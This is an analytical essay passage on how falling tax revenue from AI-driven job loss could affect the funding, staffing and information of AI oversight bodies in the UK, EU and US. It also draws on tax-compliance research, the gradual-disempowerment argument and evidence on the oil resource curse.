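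French officials have used AI on aerial photographs to find swimming pools that owners had not declared for property tax. A trial in nine departments found more than 20,000 by 2022 and raised about €10 million. The software worked because pools are visible from the air, so this method would not detect a designer's payments from households.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can go wrong when officials trust a risk score. The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used a self-learning model to choose which claims to check, and one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that ruined some of them. Strict laws and officials' prejudices also contributed to the scandal, over which the government resigned in January 2021. A similar model could easily flag new freelancers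 with irregular income and incomplete records, and an agency with few experienced staff would be slower to notice the model's mistakes.

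## What weaker public finances would mean for overseeing advanced AI

The IRS lost more than a quarter of its staff in a year of record tax revenue, so a government can weaken an agency without running short of money. Conversely, a government that loses much of its revenue may still be able to pay for AI oversight, because the bodies responsible for it are so small. Weaker public finances could affect oversight less directly, by making it harder to hire experts, check what developers report, or impose rules on companies whose taxes the government needs.

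### What oversight costs now

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, often before their release. Its parent department gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30 to maintain its current operations (DSIT, 2025). A year later, the government promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the institute spread the extra money evenly over the three years to 2029/30, it would have £100 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models (DSIT, 2026).

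The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Recent hiring has brought the total to about 165, according to the trade site Forkast. If each employee costs €150,000 a year in pay and overheads, which is only a guess, the office's staff cost about €25 million a year.

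The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

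| Body | Yearly cost | Staff | Share of government revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million, before the extra £120 million | Over 100 technical staff | 0.005% |
| EU AI Office | About €25 million for staff (estimate) | 140 to 165 | About 0.01% of the EU budget |
| US center | $10 million | No permanent director | 0.0002% |

The British share is based on government receipts of about £1.3 trillion. This figure follows from forecasts in the *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) by the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's independent fiscal forecaster.

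AI companies spend far more than the bodies that test their models. In early 2026 Amazon told investors it planned about $200 billion of capital spending that year across its whole business, much of it on AI. At that rate, it spends the American center's annual budget every 26 minutes. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the mismatch, because testing a model costs far less than building one and the data centers to run it.

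### Whether a poorer government could still afford it

In the most pessimistic revenue model, by Ieong and colleagues, public finances in an average OECD country worsen by up to 28 percent over ten years once support for displaced workers is included. In the UK, a loss on that scale would be about £367 billion a year. If ministers cut every budget by the same proportion, the institute would lose £17 million of its £60 million. Sparing it would increase the shortfall by less than 0.005 percent.

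Recent budgets suggest that governments protect funding for oversight when they are worried enough about AI. The British government increased the institute's funding even though the OBR calls the country's fiscal position "very challenging". In the United States, NIST (2026) plans to raise the center's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, although the administration has asked Congress to cut NIST's laboratory programs by 14 percent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

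The center's small budget is also hard to blame on a lack of revenue. The government ran a deficit of $2.0 trillion in the first 11 months of fiscal 2026 and increased its spending by 4 percent, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), so it could borrow another $20 million for the center. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for 2026 and the center $10 million of it, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more. The president's science adviser told a House committee in January that the center could use more resources, FedScoop reported, and OpenAI has also asked for more money for it. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

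The objection that oversight is cheap is therefore right about the testing bodies but weaker for the rest of the work, which costs more. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* describes a bill that would give $414.2 million in 2027 to the American agency that controls exports of advanced technology, including AI chips. That is about 40 times the center's current budget. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) lists British spending on biosecurity, cyber defense and a new £40 million unit to detect AI systems acting outside their intended controls. With the institute's funding, these items total about £480 million.

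Programs of that size are more exposed when money is short. The OBR estimates that by 2031–32 the British government would need to spend another £11 billion a year to prevent after-inflation cuts to budgets it has not promised to protect. It also expects annual interest on government debt to grow from £109 billion to £160 billion. In an earlier scenario, unemployment that peaked at around 7 percent would add an average of £20 billion a year to borrowing, more than 300 times the institute's planned budget. If AI caused the unemployment, ministers would face this extra borrowing while also needing to spend more on defenses.

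### Charging developers for their own oversight

Governments could charge AI developers for overseeing them, as they already do in other industries. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and these now cover most of the cost of reviewing new drugs. The European Commission charges the largest online platforms up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income to supervise them. A similar fee would raise up to €5 million a year from an AI developer with a profit of €10 billion, and five such developers could pay for the AI Office's staff.

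Because the platform fee depends on profit, a company that makes a loss pays nothing. Many AI developers could make losses for years while they spend heavily on computing, so a fee based on revenue or on the size of each model would be more reliable.

Fees would protect an AI regulator's budget from a fall in wage taxes, but they would make it depend on the companies it supervises. The Food and Drug Administration negotiates its fees with the industry every five years, and critics think this gives drug companies influence over how it works. A regulator funded by equal fees from three developers would also lose a third of its income if it stopped one of them from operating. Legislators could reduce both problems by setting the fee in law and sending the money through the general budget, but this would again allow a finance ministry to cut the regulator's funding.

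The British government has already accepted help from AI companies in another form. It is spending £100 million on a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in credits to use their models. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their list price. But if the laboratory built its work around these models, it would struggle to do without them.

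### Finding people who can test a model

Finding people can be harder than finding money. In 2025 the AI Office had not yet hired a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser, though it had recruited researchers from Oxford, Google and the British institute, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its adviser. The think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose AI alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

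Leading AI companies can pay an experienced researcher several times a civil service salary. If the British institute matched an offer of £500,000 a year for each of 100 technical staff, it would spend £50 million, leaving £10 million of its planned budget for computing and all other staff. The institute has grown without doing this, so some people evidently accept less pay for public work. Recruiting them may become harder if the government responds to lost revenue by freezing civil service pay, because such freezes rarely exempt small teams of specialists.

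The American center's staffing problems have had little to do with pay. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The center has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally, and some critics fear this will soften the center's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money.

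AI systems could do some of the testing, which would reduce the number of experts a government needs. But the strongest systems available for the work come from the companies whose models the government would be testing. Government staff would still need to know enough to notice when an AI tester had missed something.

### How much governments learn from developers

European and Californian law requires developers to give governments a lot of information, but most of it comes from the developers themselves. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Act requires developers to document their general-purpose models, give that information to authorities and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks,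 biological weapons and loss of human control over AI.

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. At the end of August the office sent questions to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Forkast (2026). With the 40 safety staff it had earlier in the year, it would have little more than one person for each developer.

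California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using very large amounts of computing power. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new advanced model. They must also send the state summaries of the risks they find in using their models internally, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not let the state demand access to a model and test it, as the AI Office can.

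Both systems offer some protection to employees who speak up. The Commission has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report serious dangers, but it mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, so an engineer who discovers a problem while doing other work may have less protection. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

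In Britain and at the American center, testing depends on developers' agreement. Britain's AI minister told Parliament in March that close collaboration with developers lets the institute share information with them to reduce risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In May the MP Anneliese Dodds asked whether it was time to review this voluntary approach (Westminster Brief). She pointed out that the institute's tests had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualized images. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also rely on access that companies choose to give them. A company that disliked an evaluator's findings could offer less access next time.

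### A comparison with self-reported income

An AI developer that reports on its own models is in much the same position as a freelancer who declares her own income. Research on tax compliance therefore offers useful lessons for AI oversight, but only by analogy, because it did not cover AI developers.

| Source of information in tax | Nearest equivalent for advanced AI |
|---|---|
| An employer reports wages and withholds tax | None |
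| A freelancer declares her own income | Developers' risk plans, model reports and documents |
| An auditor examines the books | The AI Office evaluates a model, or an institute tests one by agreement |
| An employee reveals hidden pay | An employee reports a safety violation |
| A card processor reports sales | Cloud companies could report who buys large amounts of computing |

Taxpayers misreport much more of the income that nobody else reports, so a regulator that relies on developers' own accounts should expect to miss some information. The IRS's 55 percent misreporting rate for such income can't be used to estimate how much, because nobody has audited a random sample of AI developers. There is reason to expect developers to be more honest than these taxpayers, because many of their employees know about their models, and employees who know the facts are thought to keep large employers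 truthful about wages. This protection would weaken if a developer automated much of its research, because fewer people would then know what its models could do.

An AI developer may not know what its model can do, so even an honest report can be wrong. An outside tester may discover something the developer missed, whereas a tax audit mostly finds what the taxpayer already knew. The case for independent testing is therefore stronger than the case for tax audits.

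Once a model is on sale, customers, academics and security researchers test it and publish the faults they find, much as shoppers in São Paulo could check whether a shop had reported a sale. They can't test a model that a company uses only internally, so the regulator depends almost entirely on the developer and its staff for information about it.

A government could get outside information about AI companies by requiring cloud companies and chip sellers to report large purchases of computing. These reports would show that a company might be training a powerful model, but not how the model behaved. Ecuador's tax authority had a similar problem, because it learned about companies' sales but not their costs.

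Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 uses payroll records to find out what a model can do, so losing them would matter little for that kind of oversight. If people moved off payrolls, the government would instead know less about AI's effect on jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the fall in young people's employment only because a payroll company had records of millions of workers. Britain plans to spend £10 million a year studying how AI will reshape jobs. If many displaced workers became freelancers, the researchers it funds would find it harder to learn what had happened to them, and ministers would have a weaker basis for deciding how urgently to act.

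### The argument that states will stop needing citizens

If governments no longer depended on taxes from work, they might change in ways that matter more than the budget of a testing institute. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that states have served their people partly because they needed them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight in armies, and people could refuse. If AI did most of this, a government could neglect its people without going bankrupt or losing a war. This could happen without any AI system plotting against people. Companies would replace workers to save money, and the owners of AI would gain political influence, which they could use to win rules that led to more automation.

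Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a similar argument the same year in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. The name comes from the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals often end up with worse governments. A ruler who lives on oil revenue has little reason to build schools, because educated citizens add little to what he collects. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies everywhere the same lack of incentive to invest in people. They want to spread AI's abilities widely to keep power from concentrating in a few hands.

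A government might also hesitate to restrict AI companies if a few of them paid much of its revenue. If AI companies supplied a fifth of US federal revenue, or about $1 trillion a year at the 2025 level, a three-month ban on selling their models while a regulator investigated a danger could cost the Treasury around $260 billion. The same ban would cost it very little today, because about two-thirds of federal revenue still comes through employers.

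Governments can also serve people who pay them little. Pensioners pay little tax on work, yet Britain has for years raised the state pension by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5 percent, most likely because so many pensioners vote. The government recently announced reforms to make this cheaper. Citizens whose work nobody needed could still vote, but Kulveit and his co-authors would probably reply that elections protect people only while governments have other reasons to respect the result.

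### What oil states show

The best-known statistical support for the resource curse is political scientist Michael Ross's 2001 paper *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, which compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. It found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income and other differences. Ross proposed three explanations. Governments with oil revenue can tax lightly and spend freely, so people have less reason to demand a say. These governments can also afford larger security forces. And oil wealth does not move people into industrial and service jobs, where workers tend to become more educated and better organized. This last mechanism resembles what Drago and Laine fear from AI.

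Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in 2011. They argued that oil countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. If a kingdom was already a dictatorship when it struck oil, comparing it with Sweden would wrongly suggest that oil made it undemocratic. They therefore followed each country over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, to see whether it became less democratic as it relied more on natural resources. They found no such pattern, and some of their results suggested the opposite.

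Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014, using Haber and Menaldo's data. They found that oil did hinder democracy, but only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies and began to keep most of the profit. Oil mainly helped existing dictatorships survive. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far, although the result depends on where one divides the period.

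Oil states may offer only a limited warning for rich democracies. The evidence that oil keeps dictators in power is much stronger than the evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships. The timing of oil's political effects also suggests that a resource changes politics when the state itself gets the money. As long as private companies keep most of the profit from AI, the state is not in the position of an oil government, though the companies may have a great deal of influence over it. A state would move closer to that position if it replaced lost wage taxes with some of the measures economists propose, such as heavier taxes on AI profits or large public shareholdings.

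Norway shows that a democracy can take most of the profit from a resource and stay democratic. It found large oil reserves in 1969, long after it had become a democracy, and it taxes oil profits at 78 percent. It saves the state's oil income in a fund and aims to spend only about 3 percent of the fund's value a year. Drago and Laine treat Norway as an exception and credit its success to strong institutions, which other rich democracies also have to some degree.

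Norway is less reassuring about AI than it looks, however, because oil did not replace Norwegian workers. They still pay high taxes on wages and spending, so their government has continued to depend on them. No democracy has yet relied mainly on resource revenue while most of its people had no paid work.

### Governments that depend on a few companies

Ireland is probably a closer model than an oil state for how dependence on a few large taxpayers affects regulation. It has attracted American technology and drug companies with low taxes, and the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, a public watchdog, has estimated that three corporate groups paid about two-fifths of the country's corporation tax in 2022. When the European Commission ordered Ireland in 2016 to collect up to €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, the Irish government challenged the order in court, losing in 2024. Other European regulators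 complained for years that Ireland's data protection authority was slow to act against technology companies, though it fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023.

California offers evidence both for and against the dependence argument. Its budget relies heavily on income tax from high earners, many of whom are paid in technology company shares, and it still passed SB 53. But the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, partly out of concern for the state's AI industry. The EU, which earns far less from the leading AI companies, adopted stronger powers than either California or Britain. That fits the argument, but the EU also regulates many other industries more heavily than the United States does.

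A government can regulate AI lightly without depending on it for tax revenue. The American federal government still gets most of its revenue through payrolls, yet in September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. His administration has not said how it will monitor them. Competition with China and the companies' lobbying are enough to explain much of this reluctance to regulate. Reliance on AI taxes would add to it and make it harder for a later government to change course.

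### The case that fewer taxpayers would mean closer scrutiny

The opposite argument is that a few large AI companies would be much easier to watch than millions of workers. They have auditors, known addresses and data centers that use a lot of electricity. A finance ministry that relied on them for a fifth of its income would want to know what they were building, how much they earned and what might go wrong. It would have good reason to fund a capable inspectorate, because an accident that shut a company down would reduce government revenue as well as harm the public.

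This is plausible for tax, but it is less clear that officials who monitor a company's income would also monitor its safety. Until 2010, the US Minerals Management Service both collected the government's royalties from offshore drilling and policed the safety of the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded that year, killing 11 workers, the Interior Secretary broke the agency up because its duties conflicted. Its stake in oil revenue had given it a reason to keep the wells producing, and it had not inspected safety carefully.

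Governments could apply that lesson to AI by keeping safety regulators separate from tax collectors and by choosing taxes that do not make them depend on a few companies. A consumption tax collected by shops and other businesses would raise money whichever AI company did best, and revenue would barely fall if a regulator closed one company for three months. But the tax would be harder to collect, because many sellers would be small and some would hide their sales.
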